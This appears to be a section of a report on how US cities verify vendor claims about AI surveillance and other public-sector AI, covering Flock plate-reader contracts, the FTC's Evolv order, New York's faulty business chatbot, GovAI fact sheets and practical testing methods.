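The ten cases are not a random sample. A council that catches a false claim before it votes may decline to buy without anyone writing about it. The table therefore can't show how often review before a purchase succeeds.

Eight of the ten cases involve Flock, the largest vendor, whose logs are requested by campaigners across the country. Far fewer people have checked claims by Axon or Motorola, so the count doesn't show that those companies make fewer false ones.

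The number of reported cases of officer misuse depends heavily on who is looking for them. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited a Washington Post finding that at least 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers. Within about a week, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases. By early September, FOX6 News had identified at least 170 officers accused of abusing Flock data. Misconduct is very unlikely to have tripled in a month, so most of the increase probably came from more thorough reporting.

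The table includes no accuracy claims about plate readers, perhaps because few departments record false alerts. Flock says on its website that only nine of every million alerts it sends are flagged as inaccurate, according to *Clocking Flock* in the trade magazine Security Management. Roseville, California, alone counted 1,011 misreads among 1,427 alerts. At nine errors per million, Flock would have to send about 112 million alerts to produce that many. Both figures can be true if officers rarely report bad alerts to the company. Such underreporting is also the weakness in ShotSpotter's false alarm rate.

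### Undoing or ending a contract

Oshkosh's council rescinded its vote from the night before. This was different from rescinding a contract, where each side normally gives back what it received, and the council did not try to recover three years of fees. It could reverse itself so easily because the police chief spoke up within a day.

Termination is more common and ends only future service. Palo Alto's police chief described two ways to end the city's contract with Flock. The city could leave without giving a reason and pay $500 per camera for removal, or $15,000 in total. It could instead allege a material breach, but would have to give Flock 30 days to fix the problem. Either way, Flock would refund the unused part of the prepaid fees.

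The second route avoids a fee, but Flock could argue that it had already fixed the breach when it switched off out-of-state searches, long before the police knew about them. A city in that position might reasonably pay the $15,000 instead.

In nearby East Palo Alto, council members who voted for a three-year renewal in December 2025 assured residents that the city could cancel at any time if someone misused the technology, but the contract gave the city no option to leave with a refund, the Mountain View Voice reports. Reading the exit clause before the vote would have prevented this misleading assurance.

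None of the published accounts of the ten cases describes a vendor paying a buyer damages for a false statement. The greater harm to a vendor may come when other customers hear about it. On September 4, 2026, six more Wisconsin agencies announced that they were ending their Flock contracts, saying they had only just learned how much data the company took from the cameras, according to FOX6's *Flock camera pushback*. A sales email to Sheboygan had helped expose the practice, which none of those agencies had discovered themselves.

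### What the Evolv order achieved

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained a remedy for buyers that most of these cities did not. In November 2024, it accused Evolv Technologies of deceiving customers about Evolv Express, a scanner that people walk through to enter schools, stadiums and hospitals. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that the device uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects.

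According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Setting the match threshold in face recognition involves the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

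A federal court entered the agreed order on December 5, 2024. Under the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms, test results or artificial intelligence unless it already has reliable evidence for them. A school considering Evolv's scanners can therefore ask to see that evidence. The FTC's order against IntelliVision, the face recognition company, also restricted what the vendor could claim.

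The Evolv order also let schools and school districts cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after more than 45 days of use. The FTC presumably thought the excluded buyers had been better able to judge the product. Schools that canceled owed no future fees, but the order did not require Evolv to refund past ones.

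Evolv (2025) announced that only five of 65 eligible customers had canceled, giving up 24 of 237 scanners worth about $445,000 a year, and that four others had bought more. The low number of cancellations is weak evidence that Evolv's claims were true. The offer to cancel came in the middle of a school year, at least 17 months after customers had signed, and a school that accepted it would have to find another way to screen students. Even the five that canceled asked to keep their scanners until the school year ended. Evolv presents the low number as a sign of satisfaction, and for some customers it probably was.

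Cities can't count on getting a similar order. Only the FTC can bring a case under the federal law it used. All five commissioners voted for the case, but one of them opposed the part that let schools cancel their contracts (Holyoak, 2024), so a later commission might not ask for it again.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Drivers, not cities, have brought most of the reported private suits against Flock. Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* counted 23 federal cases against the company by about August 2026, most of them filed that year. A court in Northern California has combined several of them into one case, which began with a claim that Flock violated the state's law on license plate data.

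Lawsuits involving Flock have continued. In October, a Georgia man sued Flock, Coweta County and its sheriff, alleging that deputies had tracked his car for months while he was suing the sheriff over an earlier arrest (Torpey, 2026, *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*). *Cop Pitches Nationwide Class In Flock Privacy Lawsuit* (Law360) reports that a police officer has proposed a nationwide class action in Georgia. *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026), published on December 3, reports another suit over federal and out-of-state searches.

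These reports describe allegations and procedure, but no judgment against Flock. In a separate case, the Institute for Justice sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its plate readers, and the court ruled for the city without a trial. A win for drivers would not necessarily help a city that relied on a false claim, and the city could be a defendant, as Coweta County is. The suits could still help cities if they force Flock to produce settings histories and internal messages that no customer has seen.

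State officials have had one quick result. On the day the Illinois secretary of state announced that border agents had access to the state's cameras, Flock said it had paused its federal pilots. Other inquiries are broader and slower:

- **Arizona.** Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a review on August 27, 2026, that will end in a report to the governor and lawmakers. It covers other companies' plate readers as well as Flock's, according to MacDonald-Evoy (2026), in *AG Mayes to examine Flock surveillance cameras and Arizonans' privacy rights*.
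- **US Senate.** Senator Josh Hawley gave Flock until September 8 to hand over documents about who can see its data and how the company uses it, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026). He later extended the investigation to Flock's competitors.
- **South Carolina.** In October, the attorney general gave Flock 30 days to explain how its cameras identify people and share information, according to WSOC TV's *SC lawmakers seek guardrails for AI after Flock Safety inquiry* (2026).
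- **West Virginia.** Three Republican state delegates accused Flock of a "history of providing inaccurate information" to governments and threatened a subpoena. The company's chief legal officer replied that it always tries to answer truthfully, and offered another meeting, according to Lucas (2026), in *Flock Safety Faces New Questions After Lawmakers Spot Alleged 'History' of Contradictions*.

None of these four inquiries can by itself get a city its money back, but they can produce written answers, which are easier to check than what a representative says in a meeting.

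### What cities chose in 2026

| City | Decision | Main change | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona | End the contract without a replacement | No more plate reads from Flock | Deletion of old data |
| San José, California | Keep the cameras under tighter city rules | Data kept for 30 days instead of a year | Whether the sharing settings work |
| Shaker Heights, Ohio | Keep the cameras under an amended contract | Strict limits on Flock as a company | Whether Flock complies |
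| Cleveland, Ohio | Renew for six months | Limits on disclosure, and a penalty | Who has searched the data |
| Kenosha, Wisconsin | Switch to Axon | Supervisors approve searches | Axon's own claims |

San José's council voted unanimously on March 10 to keep its 500 cameras, under a contract then due to run until June. The police chief also proposed keeping cameras away from houses of worship and reproductive health clinics, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). The shorter retention period helps because it leaves less data to misuse. But these are mainly changes to the city's own rules, and they don't address a critic's claim at the meeting that Flock was either changing settings without permission or making technical mistakes. Shaker Heights, by contrast, negotiated changes to Flock's standard terms, according to the City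 of Shaker Heights (2026).

The police chief of Richmond, California, switched off the city's cameras in November 2025 after discovering a national search feature, according to Richmondside (2026). In March 2026, the council voted 4-3 to restore them until the end of the year and told the city attorney to negotiate stronger data protections, the Grandview Independent reports. The city might have had more bargaining power if it had negotiated before agreeing to restore the cameras.

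Cleveland's police warned that losing its Flock camera system would be "crippling" to investigations, according to Axios' *Council committee declines to renew Flock contract* (2026). A council committee rejected the renewal in June anyway, then approved a shorter one in July. The cameras stayed on between the two votes, even though the contract expired on June 29, according to Axios' *Cleveland's final vote on Flock* (2026).

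The six-month renewal, which passed on July 15, cost $125,000. It bars Flock from disclosing the city's data to outsiders unless a search warrant compels it, and cuts off a regional intelligence center, Signal Cleveland reports. Police must also report to the council every quarter, which leaves time for only one or two reports before the renewal ends. Council President Blaine Griffin called the period a "transition opportunity" to study safeguards and competing products, according to WYSU (2026). The council now expects to vote on an Axon deal on December 7.

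Kenosha's police chief, Patrick Patton, gave broken trust as his reason for dropping Flock. He said the department had received "a lot of promises about security and data sharing", according to TMJ4's *Kenosha says farewell to Flock, drops license plate readers*. But the city had signed its Axon contract in January, two months before Flock's email to Sheboygan, and a deputy chief had described the Axon deal in December as a way to maximize savings. The traffic data may have hastened the end of the Flock contract, but it can't have been the original reason the city chose Axon.

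### Whether anyone tested the replacements

Some cities have replaced Flock with Axon, but none of the accounts of these switches describes a city testing Axon on the claims that had caused trouble with Flock. In Grand Chute, Wisconsin, the town board canceled Flock and turned to Axon at the same meeting. "We talked with Axon and they offer a very solid product," the police chief said, according to WTAQ. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* describes several other cities that made the same switch. Some cities may have run tests that nobody reported, but an immediate replacement leaves little time for testing.

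Kenosha already has new claims to check. Patton says the department owns and operates the Axon system and stores its data internally, but FOX6 News describes Axon's evidence system, which the department also uses, as cloud-based. The city should therefore find out where the plate data is stored and which Axon employees can open it. Patton also says that Axon leaves sharing between agencies off by default. Kenosha can check this by asking another department to search for one of Kenosha's own cars.

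A few cities have allowed more time. Berkeley's council extended its plate reader contract for up to a year and sent the drones and other cameras to formal bidding, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). Oshkosh wants security recommendations before it approaches vendors. In Fitchburg, Wisconsin, the council gave police 120 days to find a provider that offers more control over data, Lee writes. The police can fit a 60-day trial into that period if they start promptly.

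### The case for keeping the cameras

Even police chiefs who have dropped Flock generally say that plate readers work. Patton credits Kenosha's plate readers with helping to solve homicides and sexual assaults. In Los Angeles, where the Flock agreement had lapsed, Chief Jim McDonnell called the technology "a very valuable investigative tool", according to Fortune (2026). Dunwoody's mayor told Lee that shoplifting had led to store closings and the loss of hundreds of jobs in the city. Flock argues that public safety "moves backwards" when a city removes the cameras.

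Mourtgos and Adams measured an 11% fall in vehicle theft, which gives the argument some support. A vendor's false statement also doesn't make the cameras useless. A city that benefits from them could reasonably keep them while it fixes the contract and checks the logs.

Supporters add that officer misuse is an old problem with a known remedy. Adams, the criminologist, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen it, because officers had misused FBI databases in the same way. Flock's August 2026 controls follow this reasoning. They include mandatory case codes and a tool that flags odd searches. The company will also require multi-factor authentication and let outside researchers report security flaws. The Record reported that the case codes had been available as an option since July 2025.

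Some evidence suggests that the flagging tool helps. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August after accusations that included searching for friends and family. The department said it learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function. But somebody has to review what such tools find. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, some of which turned out to be legitimate police work, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that certainty of review deters officers more than severity of the penalty.

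Most of these controls also apply to the police, not to Flock. They would not have led anyone to correct the representative in Oshkosh or to tell Sheboygan about the speed data. Langley has asked states to require audits and set tougher penalties for abuse, according to CNN (2026), but those proposals also concern police conduct. The American Civil Liberties Union thought the shorter retention period could be a step in the right direction and called the other changes "retreads".

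On December 2, Flock announced that it was cutting 391 jobs, 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected. *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the company had about 1,600 employees before a round of voluntary departures in October. Its workforce has therefore shrunk by more than a third in about two months. The founders wrote that the benefits to thousands of communities had kept them going through the year, and that the company had to stay financially healthy to continue.

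Flock cut staff a month before the deadline for police customers to adopt the new controls. It has not said which teams lost people, so a city that is keeping its cameras should ask who will now handle its support requests, security repairs and log exports. Flock also promised that a new product to protect against misuse would arrive within weeks, but it did not explain how the product would work, so cities can't yet test it.

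## What carries over to other AI purchases by local government

Cities also buy chatbots that answer residents' questions, software that screens benefit applications, and tools that check permit documents. Most checks that work for license plate readers also work for these products, but deciding whether the software is right takes longer without a photograph to compare with its answer. The choice of what to count matters just as much. New York officials put their business chatbot's accuracy above 95%, while the city's auditors calculated a figure as low as 85%.

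### How other AI enters a city

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which could not build AI themselves. The researchers conclude that cities get most of their AI without a competitive bid, through free accounts, purchasing cards, donations and contracts that another government negotiated. Surveillance equipment often avoids a council vote by the same routes. Nineteen interviews can't show how common each route is. The sample also leans toward large cities, and smaller ones may well review their purchases less.

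Cities sometimes get AI without buying it, because vendors add it to software they already use. Employees told the researchers that vendors had refused to let them opt out of new AI features, and that it was hard to disable features built into software they depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but few cities could drop their email system as easily. In another case, an employee believed the city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had.

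San Francisco law requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about the AI in use, and the city publishes the results in its *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The law exempts tools used only for internal administration, so the inventory probably omits many AI features that come with office software.

*Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found similar problems in English councils. Council buyers had little time or ability to question suppliers' claims, and no clear way to seek redress when a product failed. The paper drew on a workshop with 17 participants and interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations, including council employees, suppliers, regulators and central government staff. The institute had earlier reviewed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation, which used more than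 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit. *Spending wisely* explains why checking is hard, but it doesn't measure how often purchases go wrong.

It also left out AI upgrades to existing software. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide written with Britain's data protection and equality regulators, tells councils to consider the risks again when an upgrade, a new feature or a contract change introduces AI.

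### New York's business chatbot

New York launched its chatbot in September 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. Reporters tested it in 2024 and found that it gave unlawful advice, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

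The city improved some answers and added a warning to the page, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024): "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice." The warning was honest, but it removed the main reason for a business owner to use the chatbot. In March 2025 the city nevertheless expanded the chatbot to cover general city services.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows how the agency in charge arrived at its reassuring figures:

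| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers as a share of prompts "recorded" | Over 95% |
| Accurate answers as a share of all questions asked | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative ratings as a share of all answers | About 2.25% |
| Negative ratings as a share of all ratings | 71% |

If both accuracy figures count the same correct answers, the agency's version must have left out at least a tenth of the questions at the low end of the range. The two rates of negative feedback are also consistent. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated the chatbot only 70 times, and 50 of those ratings were negative. That is about 2% of the questions and 71% of the ratings. The agency's 2% figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, much as ShotSpotter's false alarm rate counts every unreported alert as correct. The 71% isn't an error rate either,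 because people who get a bad answer may be more likely to leave a rating.

In their own, simpler test, the auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal, and it replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. It couldn't answer a question about summer programs for a "kid 5 year old" but could answer one about a "5 year old kid". The auditors noted that such differences could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language.

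The agency disputed the findings and said it already ran tests designed to make the chatbot fail. As evidence, it gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save the city money. The city had taken it down by February 4. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

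### Tools that governments share

**The GovAI Coalition** is a group of US state and local governments led by San José. It had more than 150 member agencies in March 2024 and has since grown to more than 600. The earlier figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), one of whose authors works on AI for San José. The coalition's best-known tool is a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The vendor fills it in, the coalition checks that it is complete and adds it to a registry, and cities can then read it before buying.

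The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks for every configuration option and default setting. A council that received a full answer about a plate reader would have learned whether the device shared data by default. The FactSheet also asks about training data, performance and independent evaluations.

The coalition also offers a standard vendor agreement, which a city can attach to its contract. Johnson and colleagues write that it requires the vendor to have a plan for AI failures, fix them, and give the city a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities they studied planned to adopt only selected parts. The agreement doesn't help when an employee signs up for a free tool and accepts the vendor's terms online.

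San José's AI review catches more purchases because it covers all technology, regardless of price. The city gives staff three questions for spotting AI: Does the product use data to make predictions or recommendations? Does it support or replace human decisions? Does its marketing contain words such as "personalized" or "adaptive"? One yes may be enough to treat the product as AI, even if the vendor never uses the term.

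Staff then judge the risk, according to the City of San José. Medium- and high-risk products need an impact assessment and a written protocol for their use. The city lists approved systems that affect the public in an open register and continues to monitor the riskiest ones. The city's *Digital Privacy Precedent*, a list of past decisions, states that it has rejected some technologies outright.

San José's rules and reports on its plate readers cover what happens after approval. The city's *Data Usage Protocol (DUP) for Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Technology* (2022) requires officers who have not verified an alert to have a separate legal reason to stop the car. In its *Annual Data Usage Report* (2024), the city publicly reported that it had 149 cameras and intended to have more than 400, so residents could learn of the expansion before it was complete.

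**Utah's procurement principles** came out of the state's dispute over Banjo. A commission of technical, public policy, business and public safety experts wrote them for any state or local buyer, since such a group would have been hard to assemble for every contract. Route Fifty (2021) counts 12 principles. They include planning for continued validation after purchase and checking the vendor's key staff and finances, according to KSL's *Utah audit of Banjo deal highlights concerns with AI, government contracts*. The most useful one for checking claims concerns accuracy and efficiency: "Do not rely on anecdotes as validation of these claims" (quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune, 2021).

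It has become harder to follow the principle that buyers should make vendors obtain consent from the people whose data trained the software. A company that builds its product on another firm's general-purpose model usually can't find out whose data trained that model.

### What completed fact sheets prove

For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed GovAI fact sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees. Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. But 21 sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. No sheet earned the top score for performance, which required a detailed account of the test. Everyone in the study came from organizations involved with the coalition, so other vendors may disclose even less.

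The researchers quote one vendor's answer about training data for "urban object detection", a task close to what surveillance cameras do. It contains four statements:

| The vendor's statement | What it is worth | What the city should request |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assembled the data from in-house and commercial sources | A fact someone could check, but too vague to use | The names of the sources, and the cities and conditions they cover |
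| The company used "proprietary methods" to collect it | A refusal to answer | A description under a confidentiality agreement |
| The collection was legal | The vendor's own legal opinion | Licenses and contracts |
| The work exceeded "industry best-practice standards" | Advertising | The name of the standard, and of whoever checked |

None of this is evidence that the software works, and the researchers gave it the lowest score. The maker of an office chatbot gave a more useful answer, reporting 79.5% precision against a target of 90%. A vendor has little reason to invent a result that falls short of its own target. But without the test questions, a city can't tell whether the chatbot would be as precise for its own staff.

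A form filled in by the buyer can offer just as little evidence. On a City of San José review form for Vigilant's commercial license plate database, the police department wrote that the product would "augment the investigation of crime". That entry records a purpose the city can hold its police to, but it is not evidence of a benefit.

Vendors understandably said little in their fact sheets, because competitors can obtain the sheets through public records laws and small companies fear giving away their methods. The Federation of American Scientists proposes making fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. This would produce more sheets but might not make them better, because a vendor can answer every question and still disclose nothing. Cities also have to be willing to refuse a sale. In one city Johnson and colleagues studied, an IT director with the authority to reject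 a product did so after the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary".

### Checks that transfer

| Check | For a chatbot | For a tool that screens applications or documents |
|---|---|---|
| Define the measure | Correct answers as a share of all questions asked, with refusals counted separately | Valid applications wrongly flagged, and invalid ones missed |
| Test on local data | Real questions from the city's help line | Files that staff also judge, without seeing the software's result |
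| Read the logs | A random sample of conversations every month | Cases in which staff overruled the software |
| Demand a live demonstration | City staff type the questions | City staff choose the files |
| Write the claim into the contract | A pass mark on the city's questions | A separate pass mark for each kind of error |
| Recheck after updates | The same questions, plus some new ones | The same files, plus some recent ones |

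A city could test a chatbot on 200 real questions for which its staff have written correct answers. Staff would ask each question five times, three times in the original words and twice reworded. If writing each answer takes 15 minutes and marking each of the 1,000 replies takes one minute, the test would take about 67 hours. If the chatbot passed 90% of the questions, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

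The city should count a question as passed only if all five replies are correct. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would give five correct replies to only 59% of questions (0.9 to the fifth power). Real errors tend to cluster on hard questions, so the actual share would probably be higher. Requiring five correct replies would still have caught the inconsistent answer about business trash, which a single try could have missed. The test should also include questions where a wrong answer could lead someone to break the law. New York's reporters found serious faults with only a few such questions.

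Permit software is easier to test, because a city already has people who do the same work. San José tried a tool from CivCheck while its staff continued to review applications by hand, according to Axios' *What SF can learn from San Jose's AI deployment* (2025). The software's mistakes do little harm this way, and the city can compare the two sets of results. Reviewers should finish before they see the software's findings, or they may simply agree with them.

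Johnson and colleagues found that cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a product. A city in that position can insist on a demonstration with its own questions, then agree to a short trial that it can leave without penalty.

### Where the checks run into trouble

An officer can compare a plate number with a photograph in seconds, but whether a family qualifies for help can depend on documents, exceptions and a caseworker's judgment. By October 2025, families had submitted 140,760 childcare applications through New York's online portal, and the city had found 65,369 of them (46%) ineligible. The comptroller wanted the portal to warn applicants whose income or child's age seemed to rule them out. The agency replied that there were exceptions, such as those for homeless families and children with special needs.

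That dispute was about simple rules, not AI, but a score learned from past cases would have the same problem. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 applications as ineligible, but 40 of those families qualify. A vendor could call the flags 96% accurate. If the warning persuades the 40 families to give up, the city will never make the decisions that would have revealed the errors. A fair trial would keep the warnings hidden and let caseworkers decide every application as usual. Comparing the tool's flags with past decisions is a weaker test, because the tool may score well by repeating the caseworkers' mistakes.

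A chatbot's written answers are hard to mark because an answer can be accurate but omit a permit that a restaurant needs. Two people should mark each answer, and the city attorney may have to settle some disagreements. Chatbot logs help, but they may contain private details that residents typed, so the city also has to limit who reads them.

The seller may not control the model its product runs on. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer some questions because they relied on a model such as GPT-4 and had no access to information about its training. New York's chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, and the city kept updating the information behind it. A test result may no longer describe the product a few months later, even if the seller has changed nothing.

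Buyers have begun to plan for changes to AI after the contract award, and the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* has a section on them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should track versions, review systems periodically and decide in advance what would make them shut one down. A promise to keep the old model may be worthless if the company that runs it retires it. A city would do better to require notice of any change it can't prevent, a repeat of the test, and the right to switch the product off and stop paying if the product fails.

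### Whether small governments can afford it

A town with one IT employee can't do all of this for every product. One purchasing specialist told Johnson and colleagues, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Employees in smaller cities were also less likely to know about the shared tools. The objection is strong, but it applies mainly to towns that work alone.

Pooled testing would cut the cost most. Ten towns in one state could share a set of chatbot questions about state law, and each could add a few about its own rules. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition help governments share their experience as past customers, which would be cheaper still. But results depend on local conditions, as the two very different tests of Essex's face recognition cameras showed, so towns can share questions and methods more safely than scores.

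State auditors can employ specialists whom no town could hire. According to the Utah State Auditor's *State Privacy Office*, Utah's privacy auditor covers more than 1,800 government entities and concentrates on high-risk uses of data. It can't examine every purchase for so many entities, and buyers need to check more than privacy. County bodies can also help. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) examined whether the operators of more than 500 plate readers in the California county complied with state law and their own policies. One such inquiry can serve many small police departments, although it doesn't measure how accurately the cameras read plates.

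**Shared contracts** save money but can spread bad terms as easily as good ones. Johnson and colleagues found that cities which joined another government's contract often did not renegotiate it. Later buyers can benefit if the first buyer included a performance test and a right to leave, but they will probably accept the product "as is" if the first buyer did. A county or state purchasing office is therefore the best place to spend money on a good lawyer and a proper test.

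A small town can also check riskier tools more thoroughly, as San José does. If a tool summarizes public meetings, the town needs little more than someone who attended to read the summaries. Software that helps decide who gets housing needs a real trial, and a town that can't arrange one should keep making those decisions without the software. The Local Government Association's guide describes not buying as a legitimate outcome.

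For a simple chatbot, even 50 well-chosen questions are useful. If it answers all 50 correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 6%. If it gets several wrong, the town can stop testing after only a few days' work.
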